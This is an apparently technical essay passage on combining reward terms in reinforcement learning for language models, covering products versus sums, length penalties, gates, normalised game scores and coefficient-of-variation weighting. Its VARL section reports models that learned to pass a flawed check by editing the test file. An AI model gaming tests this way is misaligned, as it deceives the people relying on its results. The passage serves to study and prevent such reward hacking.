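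There is a simpler way to get a legitimate product from reward model scores, which is to add them. If we train on *r*₁ + *r*₂, the optimal policy is proportional to

π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*₁(*x*, *y*)/β) · exp(*r*₂(*x*, *y*)/β).

As with a single reward, the unknown shifts for each prompt cancel when we make the probabilities sum to 1, so we don't need a reference.

Under the independence assumption, the sum also gives a ratio of probabilities. With both scores measured from references, exp(*r*₁ + *r*₂) is the probability that an answer is good on both properties divided by the probability that it is bad on both. This ratio is 0.81/0.01 = 81 for Wang and colleagues' first answer and 0.4455/0.0055 = 81 for their second. Changing a reference multiplies every answer's ratio by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *MIRO* (2025) uses the same assumption in image generation to write the log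 of the odds of high scores against low scores on every reward as a sum of log-odds.

The odds leave out the cases in which an answer succeeds on one property and fails on the other. This happens 18% of the time for the first answer and 55% for the second. A designer who considers a single failure serious therefore has a reason to prefer the product of probabilities, even though it requires a reference and calibrated scores.

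Adding raw scores also doesn't determine how much weight each score should get. One extra point raises the log-odds of both properties by the same amount, but that increase may matter much more for safety than for helpfulness. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, say that differences in scale and calibration make such weights unreliable. They show that the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that sum to 1, is proportional to a weighted product of the optimal policies for the separate rewards. Their method trains a policy for each reward and combines the policies when the model generates an answer, so a developer can change the weights without retraining.

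To keep a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another, the method also penalises answers that fail on any reward. The penalty depends on the geometric mean of σ(*Âₖ*), where *Âₖ* is an answer's GRPO advantage on reward *k*. The reference is therefore the sampled group's average score, which maps to 0.5. Since the advantage is measured in standard deviations of the group, σ(*Âₖ*) isn't the probability that anyone would prefer the answer, and the same answer can get a different value in a different group.

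## How do trained systems behave when their rewards are multiplied?

So far, we have looked at how a product ranks a fixed set of answers. But training pushes a system towards whatever raises the reward most easily, and that can be different for a product and a sum.

### Simulated robots

Robotics researchers were multiplying rewards years before the language-model experiments described below. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2018, builds many of its rewards from terms between 0 and 1. A function called "tolerance" scores a measurement, such as the height of a robot's torso. The score is 1 within a target range and drops as the measurement moves further outside it, to a minimum of 0.

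A two-legged walker's reward at each step is its standing score multiplied by (5*m* + 1)/6, where *m* is its speed score. It gets 1/6 for standing upright without moving (*m* = 0) and 1 for walking upright at the target speed. If the factor were *m* itself, a walker still learning to stand would get nothing until it also moved forward.

Multiplying by (5*m* + 1)/6 ranks behaviour in the same way as multiplying by *m* + 1/5. This moves the zero of the speed score by a fifth of its range, so standing earns some reward even when the speed score *m* is zero. HumanoidBench, a 2024 set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, also multiplies a standing score by a speed score in its walking task.

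### Rewarding shorter answers

Language models often write longer and longer answers as reinforcement learning continues. Reward models tend to favour long answers, and on maths problems extra reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct result. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³, which multiplies the reward *R* by a length factor *S*:

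*R* × *S*, where *S* = 1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄).

Here ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers GRPO samples for the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.33, the value used for maths, the factor is 0.86 for an answer half the average length, 0.75 for one of average length and 0.60 for one twice the average length.

The more common approach is to add a length term, so that the reward is *R* + λ*S*. A short wrong answer then gets a higher reward than a long one. GRPO makes this worse by normalising the rewards within each group. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a problem, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens (pieces of words). *R* is 0 for all of them, so their rewards differ only in λ*S*. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so the advantages are 1.50, −0.09, −0.09 and −1.32 whether λ is 1 or 0.001. Training therefore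 favours the shortest wrong answer even when λ is small. If we multiply instead, all four rewards are 0 and the group has no effect.

Li and colleagues compared the training curves of the two approaches. With every λ they tried, adding the length term made answers shrink quickly and the task reward fall, while with the product the task reward kept improving. The calculation above suggests one reason why none of these λ values worked, since on hard problems groups often contain only wrong answers.

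Even when rewards are multiplied, training can discourage long correct answers. If all four answers in the example are correct, each product is *S* and the advantages are again 1.50, −0.09, −0.09 and −1.32, so training discourages the longest answer. Li and colleagues show that no choice of α prevents this when all the answers are correct, so they discard groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. For the remaining groups, they choose the largest α that almost always gives a top-scoring answer of average length an advantage of at least 0.

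### What do the length results compare?

The table gives results after 800 training steps on two sets of maths problems, AIME24 and MATH500. The two rows with a "spread-based penalty" show an earlier method at two settings.

| Training method | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Length limit, 4k | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
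| Length limit, 8k | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Spread-based penalty, 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Spread-based penalty, 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

GR³ has the highest score on both sets and uses 32% fewer tokens than standard GRPO on AIME24 and 58% fewer on MATH500. But we can't tell from these figures whether multiplying is better than adding, because the spread-based method is also a product when *R* can only be 0 or 1. It subtracts a penalty λ*s*, where *s* is between 0 and 1, from the reward of correct answers only, which gives *R* × (1 − λ*s*). Li and colleagues prove that with 0-or-1 rewards, multiplying is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from correct answers.

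The two methods differ in how they measure length. The earlier one takes an answer's distance from the average length and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's lengths. On an easy problem, the answers have nearly the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens can bring a large penalty. Li and colleagues think this is why the method shortened reasoning so severely on MATH500 and lost up to 27 points. GR³ divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when the answers have similar lengths.

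GR³ also didn't always improve on standard GRPO. On one coding benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 with GR³ and 42.4 with standard GRPO, although with GR³ it used 7,504 tokens per answer instead of 10,956.

### Negative scores reverse the incentive

A maths answer gets 0 or 1, but a reward model's raw score for a chat answer can be negative. The table shows the product of such a score and the length factor, with α = 0.33.

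| Raw score | Answer of average length | Answer twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1.50 | −1.20 |

As with negative helpfulness and safety scores, a negative factor reverses the effect of the other, so when the score is −2, the longer answer gets the higher reward. Training on these products would encourage the model to pad its worst answers. Comparisons also leave the zero of the scores arbitrary for each prompt, so the model could learn to shorten its answers to one prompt and lengthen equally good answers to another.

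Adding a large constant to every score would keep the products positive, but it would also change the weights, as shifting any factor does. The larger the constant, the more brevity would count.

Li and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the raw score with σ(*r* − *r*_ref), a conversion they took from Fu and colleagues. They give training stability as their reason, but the conversion also removes the arbitrary zero and keeps the factor between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 3 points below the reference gets a factor of about 0.05, so its length has little effect on its reward, but the length incentive never reverses.

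They also say that multiplying extends naturally to "arbitrary reward scales". This is too broad, since the formula needs scores that are never negative and have a meaningful zero. Their own analysis assumes that *R* is between 0 and 1. The reversal follows from the formula, but they didn't test it by training a model on negative scores.

With the converted scores, GR³ worked well for chat. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 77.2 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and its answers averaged 1,171 tokens. Standard GRPO raised the score to 90.6 but doubled the average length to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with an average length of 1,178 tokens.

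The penalty strength for chat was α = 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for maths. So although multiplying removes the coefficient λ, the developer still has to choose α, and the right value can vary widely between tasks. The value for chat is probably so small because chat answers to the same prompt often get similar scores. With this α, doubling an answer's length from the average lowers its reward by only about 0.13%, but GRPO's normalisation magnifies small differences when the whole group has similar rewards.

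The researchers also tried applying the length penalty only to chat answers that scored above a threshold. Every threshold they tried led to lower task rewards than standard GRPO and to answers shorter than the original model's. They attribute both results to the sudden jump in the penalty at the threshold.

### Multiplying correctness by a probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, want a model's outputs to be correct and also to resemble good examples, called demonstrations. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

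*c* × *D*,

where *c* is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. *D* comes from a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that the output is a demonstration and not the model's own work. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so if the model overuses some trick, the discriminator can learn to recognise it and *D* falls.

Damani and colleagues compared VARL with training on the check alone.

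| Task | Check alone | VARL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in programs | Learned to rewrite whole programs | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as people's |
| Writing stories | Slightly higher win rate than VARL, but over half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with more varied stories |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a flawed check | Learned to cheat | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with about 1% cheating |

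For stories, the "check" was whether another language model judged the story better than one written by a human. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the file that tested the solution, so it could pass by editing the test. The demonstrations for this task came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating.

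Even with the usual drift penalty, models trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength the researchers tried. Under VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the model's own work. They caution that this depends on the demonstrations containing mostly good behaviour.

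They also trained models on the sum *c* + *D*. This made little difference in bug fixing, but it made a large difference in the arithmetic puzzles because, under the sum, a model that cheats still gets the full point for passing the check, even if the discriminator detects the cheating.

As a made-up example, suppose *D* is 0.02 for cheating and 0.5 for honest outputs, which is the value the discriminator should give when it can't tell them from demonstrations. Suppose also that an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, as at the start of training.

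| Reward | Honest success | Honest failure | Average honest attempt | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* + *D* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.02 |
| *c* × *D* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| *c* × (*D* + 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.02 |

Cheating earns a higher reward than honest attempts under the sum, but a lower one under the product. In the last row, where 1 is added to *D* before multiplying, cheating again earns the higher reward. A product therefore discourages cheating only if the second factor is close to zero for outputs that cheat. *D* has a meaningful zero, at which the discriminator gives the output no chance of being a demonstration.

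In bug fixing, the model had no comparable shortcut. Smaller edits looked more like human ones and raised *D* gradually, so both the sum and the product rewarded them.

### Why the second factor must not be negative

The researchers considered several functions *g*(*D*) before choosing *D* itself. The average reward is the share of outputs that pass the check multiplied by the average of *g*(*D*) among those outputs. The paper's formula instead averages *g*(*D*) over all outputs, which gives the same result only if passing the check is uncorrelated with *g*(*D*). The researchers require the average of *g*(*D*) never to be negative, because otherwise passing the check more often would lower the reward.

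The log-odds, log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), don't meet this requirement. If *D* is 0.2, the log-odds are −1.39, so a correct output gets −1.39 and a wrong one gets 0. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 100% would lower the average reward from −0.69 to −1.39. Damani and colleagues show this problem mathematically but don't train a model on the log-odds.

The log-odds are unsuitable as a factor in a product. A factor of 0 has to mean that the output deserves no credit, but the log-odds are 0 when an output is equally likely to be a demonstration or the model's own. The square root of the odds, √(*D*/(1 − *D*)), has a suitable zero but no upper limit, so a few outputs could get huge rewards and make training unstable. *D* has the same zero and never exceeds 1, so it avoids both problems.

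### Gates when almost every attempt fails

A gate is a factor that lets other reward terms count only when an answer is correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about fixing failed training runs, describes one in a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that looks up information to answer questions. The first version of the reward was a weighted sum that rewarded correct answers and answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalised excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formatted commands. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

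Verma changed the reward to

*F* + *F*σ(*F*) × *B*,

where *F* measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1, and *B* is the weighted sum of the terms for search behaviour. The gate *F*σ(*F*) is 0 when *F* is 0, 0.31 when *F* is 0.5 and 0.73 when *F* is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore earns nothing for good searching.

*B* can be negative because it includes penalties. If the reward were only the gate multiplied by *B*, a correct answer with *B* = −0.5 would get −0.37, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. Adding *F* separately raises the reward for the correct answer to 0.63. A fully correct answer then gets more than a completely wrong one unless *B* is below about −1.37. The separate terms in Keeney and Raiffa's formula protect against this in a similar way. But the gate also switches off the penalties for wrong answers, so twenty pointless searches don't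 lower the reward when *F* is 0.

Verma's better reason for using a smooth gate is that it gives partial credit to answers that are nearly right. The book also argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but this isn't a strong reason because GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its derivative.

In the book's ablations, the agent trained without a gate kept learning for longer than one trained on *F* alone, but it performed worse than the agent trained with the gate, and its performance later declined. This evidence is less reliable than it sounds because two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't been able to reconcile them.

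A gate can also remove nearly all the signal. If *F* is close to 0 on almost every attempt, the terms for search behaviour rarely affect the reward. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts and GRPO samples eight answers at a time. With a gate of 0 or 1, about 85% of the groups contain no correct answer, so every reward in them is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 20%, this happens in only 17% of groups. Verma recommends first training the model to imitate examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

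*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same issue by training in two stages. When fewer than half of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, the first stage breaks the problem into sub-questions with checkable answers. A sub-question earns credit only if the model answers it and all the earlier ones correctly, so the credit is a product of factors that are each 0 or 1. With four sub-questions, a model earns 0.25 if it gets only the first two right and 0 if it gets only the last two right, which stops it from collecting credit for guesses.

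The second stage returns to the original problems and multiplies a score for reasoning quality by a correctness gate. By then, the model produces more correct answers to compare. The order seems to matter, since training on the two stages in sequence gave an average accuracy of 66.35% on four benchmarks, compared with 60.98% for training on a mixture of both rewards from the start.

### Factors that cannot reach zero

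In the second stage, another language model labels each step of a correct answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error. The reward is

*U* × (1 − 0.05*m*)(1 − 0.20*d*)(1 − 0.25*v*)(1 − 0.40*e*) × 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(*N* + 1)),

where *U* is the share of useful steps, *m*, *d*, *v* and *e* are the shares of the other four kinds, and *N* is the number of steps. Wrong answers get 0.

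Suppose a correct answer has 30 steps, of which 60% are useful, 20% mechanical, 10% redundant and 10% errors. The penalty factors multiply to 0.93 and the length factor is 0.37, so the reward is about 0.21.

Liu and colleagues call this bounded multiplication. They didn't want one bad category to reduce the whole reward to 0, as it could in an ordinary product, so the error factor, for instance, can never fall below 0.6. They also didn't want to add the terms, because a short answer could then make up for poor reasoning.

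We can rewrite the error factor as

1 − 0.40*e* = 0.40 × [(1 − *e*) + 1.5].

Multiplying by it therefore ranks answers the same way as multiplying by the share of error-free steps plus 1.5. For mechanical steps, the added constant is 19, so those steps matter much less. As with the walker's speed score, the designers control how much each factor matters by shifting its zero point.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with the average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

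| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 55.80% | 6,936 |
| First stage | 65.86% | 6,948 |
| Both stages | 66.35% | 5,815 |
| Both stages, without the useful-step factor | 58.81% | 4,281 |
| Both stages, without the penalty factors | 60.86% | 5,328 |
| Both stages, without the length factor | 63.33% | 7,882 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. The multiplied quality score added only half a percentage point, but it shortened the answers by 16%. Removing any factor from the score lowered accuracy below its level before the second stage. This suggests that the factors work well together, but not that multiplying them is better than adding them, because removing a factor also changes what the reward measures.

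### Meaningful zeros and intended trade-offs

The factors in these studies lie on different kinds of scale.

| Factor | What 0 means | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The output fails | Absolute |
| Discriminator's probability | The output is certainly not a demonstration | Absolute |
| Overlap with the correct answer | Nothing in common | Absolute |
| Share of useful steps | No step is useful | Absolute |
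| σ(*r* − *r*_ref) | The answer is certain to lose to the reference | Absolute, if the probabilities are calibrated |
| Raw reward-model score | Nothing in particular | Difference scale for each prompt |

Only the last factor has an arbitrary zero, and Li and colleagues convert it before multiplying. The other factors can be multiplied meaningfully, but their product can still represent the wrong trade-off.

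VARL's reward for fixing bugs can favor a less reliable model. If one model always produces a working fix in an unfamiliar style, with *D* = 0.1, and another produces a conventional fix with *D* = 0.5 that works only 30% of the time, their average rewards are 0.10 and 0.15. Most programmers would presumably prefer the fix that always works. The probability *D* has a fixed unit and a natural zero, but a fix that is five times as likely to be a person's work isn't therefore five times as valuable. This problem didn't show up in the experiments, where VARL's fixes were about as accurate as those of a model trained on the check alone.

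A benchmark can show that a model became more accurate or wrote less, but finding out whether the reward made the trade-offs people wanted requires asking people. Liu and colleagues partly did this by having three experts compare 200 pairs of answers, each with one from SCOPE-RL and one from a model trained only on final answers. The experts preferred SCOPE-RL's answer overall in 70.5% of cases. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the comparison supports the quality score but doesn't show how much quality is worth relative to correctness. It also doesn't compare the product with a sum of the same terms.

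### Has anyone tested a shifted factor?

The most direct test of whether an arbitrary zero matters would be to add a constant to one factor, retrain the system and compare the results. None of the experiments in this section does this to a correctness score, a discriminator's probability or a reward-model score. The closest is Wang and colleagues' ablation that set the reference to 0 for every prompt. It moved the zero by a different amount for each prompt and performed worse than no conversion.

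The experiments on the strength of GR³'s length penalty are also relevant. If *x* is an answer's length relative to the average, we can write the length factor as

1/(1 + α*x*) = (1/α) × 1/(*x* + 1/α).

GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor of 1/α, so changing α amounts to adding a different constant to the relative length before dividing by the sum. The constant is 1 when α is 1, about 3 when α is 0.33 and 10 when α is 0.1. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that α = 1 made answers much shorter but limited the gains in accuracy. Lowering α from 0.33 to 0.1 made answers longer and changed accuracy little. The size of the constant therefore mattered, though between 3 and 10 it mostly affected length. However, the researchers were tuning the constant deliberately, and the zero point of length was never in doubt.

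VARL's arithmetic puzzles would suit a direct test. A researcher could train one model on *c* × *D* and another on *c* × (*D* + 1). Both rewards rank outputs in the same order, except that the second also ranks a correct output with *D* = 0 above a wrong one. If the example with made-up numbers is realistic, the second model should learn to cheat.

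## When is dividing one reward by another meaningful?

Moving the zero of an interval scale can change the quotient of two values, just as it can change their product, but it doesn't change the quotient of two differences. We saw this with temperatures and utilities, and it also applies to returns.

### "Twice the reward"

Suppose policy A has an average return of 20 and policy B has an average return of 10. If the reward counts delivered parcels, a return of zero means no parcels arrived, so A delivers twice as many as B on average. But if the developer cares only about how policies rank, potential shaping is allowed, and it subtracts the starting state's potential from every return. A potential of 5 changes the returns to 15 and 5, so A's return is now three times B's. A potential of −10 changes them to 30 and 20, so A's return is only 1.5 times B's.

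We can avoid this by measuring both returns relative to a third policy's. If policy C has a return of 4, A gains 16 over C and B gains 6. Shaping doesn't change either gain, so A's gain is about 2.7 times B's under every version of the reward.

In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) draw a similar distinction. They study how to convert agents and environments from one formal version of reinforcement learning to another. An ordinary conversion must preserve which of two agents gets the higher return. A "scaling transformation" must also preserve every statement that one agent's return is less than *k* times another's. Doubling all returns meets both requirements, but adding 10 to them meets only the first. For example, 4 is less than half of 10, but 14 isn't less than half of 20.

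Percentage improvements have the same problem, because they divide a difference by a level. A rise from 10 to 12 is a 20% improvement, but if we add 90 to every return, the rise is from 100 to 102, or 2%. With negative returns, even the sign can be wrong. A rise from −10 to −8 is an improvement, but dividing the change of 2 by −10 gives −20%. For a reward model trained on comparisons, a developer should report either the difference in score between answers to the same prompt, which has a fixed unit, or the share of comparisons that the new model wins.

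Roberts and colleagues point out that "10% higher" is meaningless on an interval scale, but one of their examples is wrong. They claim that one climate policy could achieve a 10% larger temperature decrease than another in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius. A decrease is a difference between two temperatures, so the ratio of two decreases is the same on both scales. Decreases of 1.1 °C and 1 °C equal 1.98 °F and 1.8 °F, so the first is 10% larger in both units.

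A percentage can also be meaningful but one-sided. If an agent's success rate rises from 98% to 99%, the agent succeeds about 1% more often and fails half as often. Both statements are meaningful because probabilities lie on an absolute scale.

### Normalised game scores

Researchers who test an agent on many video games can't simply average its points, because one game may award thousands of points where another awards ten. A common solution is to compare the agent with a player who presses buttons at random and with a human:

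normalised score = (agent − random)/(human − random).

If the agent gets 600 points, the random player 100 and the human 1,100, the normalised score is (600 − 100)/(1,100 − 100) = 0.5. If we triple all the points and add 10, the three scores become 1,810, 310 and 3,310, and the normalised score is 1,500/3,000, which is still 0.5. Every positive affine change gives the same result, because the subtractions cancel the added constant and the division cancels the multiplier.

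Other changes to the points do affect the normalised score. Taking the logarithm of the points keeps the players in the same order but raises the agent's score from 0.5 to about 0.75. So when we use the score of 0.5, we assume that the 500 points between the random player and the agent count as much as the 500 between the agent and the human.

Each normalised score is meaningful, but an average of these scores over several games still depends on who the reference players are.

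| | Agent A | Agent B | Random player | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in game 1 | 600 | 900 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Points in game 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Normalised scores | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

A has the higher average. If the researchers then find a better human player for game 2, who gets 210 points, the agents' scores in that game fall to 0.25 and 0.1. Their averages become 0.375 and 0.45, so B ranks first even though neither agent has played any differently.

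This happens because the average gives each point in a game a weight of 1/(human − random). The better human reduced the weight of a point in game 2 from 1/50 to 1/200. A game in which the human barely beats the random player can dominate the average. If the random player gets 20 points and the human 22, an agent with 60 points gets a normalised score of 20, which adds as much to the average as matching the human in twenty games.

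### The dispute over geometric means

Computer engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s about how to summarise the speed of a computer that runs several test programs. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended the geometric mean for results divided by those of a reference machine. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) argued against it. Its main example has three computers and two programs, and each program performs 100 million operations.

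| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean of the times | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20 |
| Average of the two speeds, million operations per second | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| All operations divided by total time | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean of normalised results can give contradictory comparisons when the reference changes. In this example, if computer 1 is the reference, computer 2 takes 10 times as long on the first program and 0.1 times as long on the second, which averages 5.05. If computer 2 is the reference, computer 1 gets the same average, so each computer appears to be about five times slower than the other. The geometric mean is √(10 × 0.1) = 1 in both cases. In general, dividing by a reference machine's results divides every computer's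 geometric mean by the same number, so the choice of reference can't affect the comparison.

Smith agreed that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". Computers 1 and 2 have the same geometric mean, although computer 1 takes nine times as long to finish both programs. In another of his examples, taken from Fleming and Wallace, the computer with the longest weighted average time has the shortest weighted geometric mean. He advises adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total. Averaging the speeds is even worse because it makes computer 1 look the fastest by a wide margin. Speeds are already quotients, and the correct overall speed is the total number of operations divided by the total time.

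Smith's advice works because a second is the same unit in both programs, so adding the times gives the total time someone would wait. It also requires knowing how often people run each program. The order in the table assumes that they run both equally often. If they run program 1 a hundred times for each run of program 2, computers 1 and 2 both take 1,100 seconds and computer 3 takes 2,020.

Video games have no equivalent of total time, since a point in one game has no fixed value in another. For such cases, *On the possible merging functions* singles out the geometric mean, which needs no common unit. But that result assumes that every score has a meaningful zero. Game points may not have one, so the geometric mean of normalised scores uses the random player's score as its zero.

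In the earlier example, A's geometric mean is √(0.5 × 1.0) = 0.71 and B's is √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.57. With the better human in game 2, the means fall to 0.35 and 0.28, but A's is still 1.25 times as high as B's because the human's score cancels when we compare two agents. The random player's score doesn't cancel. If the researchers replace the random player in game 1 with a simple scripted player who gets 500 points, the agents' scores there become 0.17 and 0.67, and their geometric means become 0.41 and 0.52, so B now ranks first. Researchers who use the geometric mean therefore need to justify their choice of lower reference player.

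The geometric mean is also very sensitive to failures. An agent that only matches the random player's score in one game gets a geometric mean of 0, however well it plays fifty others. If it does worse than the random player, its normalised score is negative, and the geometric mean may not exist. Even when all scores are positive, raising one score from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising another from 0.1 to 1. A researcher who cares mostly about reaching human level would probably not treat those two improvements as equal.

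### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how spread out numbers are relative to their size. Changing the unit multiplies the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor, so the coefficient stays the same. Adding a constant changes only the mean, so the coefficient changes. A passage quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* therefore calls the coefficient of variation of Fahrenheit temperatures meaningless, along with their geometric mean.

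He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW* (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), use the coefficient of variation to decide how much weight each of several rewards should get during training. They are concerned that a model masters some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly all of its answers get full marks on one reward, the small remaining differences are mostly noise, and they can drown out a reward that the model is still learning. SAW calculates each reward's coefficient over a batch of answers and weights the rewards in proportion to these coefficients.

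For a reward that is 1 on a fraction *p* of answers and 0 on the rest, the coefficient is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). It is about 10 when 1% of answers succeed, 1 when half do and 0.1 when 99% do. SAW therefore gives more weight to rewards that the model rarely gets. The standard deviation alone couldn't do this, because it is the same at 1% and 99%.

The weights depend on where each reward's zero is. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.41. If we add 10 to each reward, the standard deviation stays the same but the mean rises to 12, and the coefficient falls to about 0.07. If two rewards both take the values 1, 2 and 3 in a batch, each gets half the weight. After we add 10 to the first, it gets 1/7 and the second gets 6/7, although the first reward distinguishes between the answers as well as before.

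He and colleagues combine SAW with two methods, GRPO and its variant GDPO. GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalises the sum, while GDPO normalises each reward before adding. Without SAW, adding a constant to one of the rewards affects neither method.

| Method | Changing the unit of one reward | Adding a constant to one reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Matters | Makes no difference |
| GRPO with SAW | Matters | Matters |
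| GDPO | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| GDPO with SAW | Makes no difference | Matters |

The unit still matters in GRPO with SAW because the weights multiply the raw rewards. If we multiply a reward by 10, its coefficient and weight stay the same, but it contributes ten times as much to the sum.

The table describes SAW without an offset. When a reward can be zero or negative, He and colleagues first subtract its lowest possible value (and add a tiny constant). The coefficient then divides the standard deviation by the mean's distance from the minimum. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither quantity as long as the minimum shifts by the same amount, so the result is meaningful if the minimum is meaningful. In their tool-calling task, the reward for correctness runs from −3 to 3 and equals 6 times the share of matching elements, minus 3. Subtracting the minimum leaves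 6 times that share, so zero means that nothing in the model's tool calls matched the correct ones.

He and his colleagues also claim that the offset preserves the order of the coefficients across rewards, which isn't true in general. Suppose one reward has a minimum of −3 and takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and another has a minimum of 0 and takes the values 3, 4 and 5. Their coefficients are 0.41 and 0.20 before the offset, and 0.16 and 0.20 after it, so the offset gives the second reward more weight than the first. The researchers acknowledge that adding a constant changes the coefficient, and that large negative minimums bring the coefficients closer together.

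For reward models, whose scores have no known minimum, it suggests subtracting the lowest score in the batch, but this would defeat the purpose of the method. Rewards of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 would become 0, 0.01 and 0.02, with a coefficient of variation of 0.82, the same as for rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A reward that the model has nearly mastered would look like one that it has barely begun to learn. Each prompt also has its own arbitrary zero, so in a batch of many prompts the unknown shifts would affect the standard deviation as well as the mean.

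The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and rewards with known ranges. The table shows both accuracy on a tool-calling test and a language model's ratings of summaries.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion parameters | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
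| Summaries, out of 20 | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

SAW improved every overall result, but the gains in tool calling range from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points, and He and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. SAW also did slightly better overall than a method that sets the weights by comparing the rewards' gradients. That method made each training step take more than two and a half times as long, while SAW added less than 3%. So SAW seems to help a little when the minimums are known, and it adds little training time. All the experiments used two rewards, and none tested how moving a reward's zero would change the trained model.

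### Can a measure of shortfall ignore both scale and shift?

The difference between two returns depends on the unit, and their ratio depends on the zero. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, observe that a measure that depends on neither cannot show how far one return falls short of another.

Lazzati and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They measure how badly a proposed reward fits that behaviour by how much return the expert loses under it. In their example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and bad vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin. One proposed reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1. Another gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the first is clearly closer.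 The expert loses 0.01 under the first and 2 under the second.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change this loss, but rescaling the reward does. Dividing the second reward by 1,000 reduces its loss to 0.002, so this reward appears to fit better than the first, although it still ranks the soup highest. Lazzati and colleagues also consider the expert's return divided by the best possible return, for rewards that are never negative. Rescaling doesn't affect this ratio, but adding a constant does. For example, returns of 8 and 10 have a ratio of 0.8, and adding 90 to both raises the ratio to 0.98.

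Suppose a function *f* of two returns ignores both kinds of change, so that

*f*(*aJ*₁ + *b*, *aJ*₂ + *b*) = *f*(*J*₁, *J*₂)

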